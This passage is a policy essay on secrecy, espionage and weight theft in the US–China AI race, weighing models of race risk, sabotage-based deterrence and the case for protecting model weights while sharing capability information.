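In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached the more qualified conclusion that revealing capabilities raises the overall risk only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. Their model assumes that the team with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. Under that assumption, information about capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals that learn they are close cut corners, while those that learn they are far apart relax.

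How much a lead in AI matters depends on how the technology develops. If companies are mainly competing for customers, as Andrew Lohn says Chinese ones are, a small lead matters little and second place is still very valuable. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, and tighter secrecy about progress would be more useful.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw almost the opposite lesson in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems about to give one country lasting dominance, first by hacking it and in the extreme case by attacking its data centres. Fear of sabotage should deter each side from trying, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It works only if each state can see roughly what the other is doing, so they want governments to spy on foreign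 AI projects.

On this view, perfect American counterintelligence could be destabilising, because the Chinese government might assume the worst if it could see nothing. The worry has some historical precedent. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had very few. The United States continued its own build-up even after learning this.

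Deterrence by sabotage may be harder with AI than with missiles. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot detect a better training method, and a training run that could produce a dangerous system may look much like the one before it. A state could therefore attack over a false alarm or miss a dangerous project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who propose this kind of deterrence, also want governments to keep model weights away from terrorists, so they are not arguing for poor security.

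The strongest case for protecting AI companies is that theft gives a rival capability as well as knowledge. In the two-team example, if the leader is ahead by 0.6 and both teams know it, the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If the other team steals enough to halve the gap, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without falling behind, and the risk rises to 70 percent. The model is an argument against knowing a rival's position, but it also provides a powerful reason to stop a rival from copying the work.

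Real estimates support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Chinese models are about half a year behind, so an American company that found a worrying flaw could delay a release for two or three months and still be ahead. If its model had already been stolen, it would have to decide whether to delay while a rival ran the same system. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, similarly argues that a secure lead would give American developers enough margin to take safety seriously.

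Theft also lets more people misuse a model. Whoever has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall or correct the copy, or see how anyone uses it. If the thief publishes the weights, criminals get them too. A six-month gap limits this harm, because Chinese developers may soon build something similar on their own. But if the model can find software flaws, defenders need those six months to patch them.

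These arguments conflict less if a government treats AI companies' progress and the means of copying it as separate secrets. It could protect weights and training methods most strongly while letting rivals learn roughly how capable American models are, through published test results or direct talks. Companies could publish safety techniques, which are worth more if everyone uses them. The separation would be imperfect, because a source in a company's leadership who can report on its progress may also overhear its methods.

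The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company can instead use the extra months to sell its product or get ahead of another American company. Better counterintelligence can therefore give developers time for caution, but can't ensure that they use it that way.
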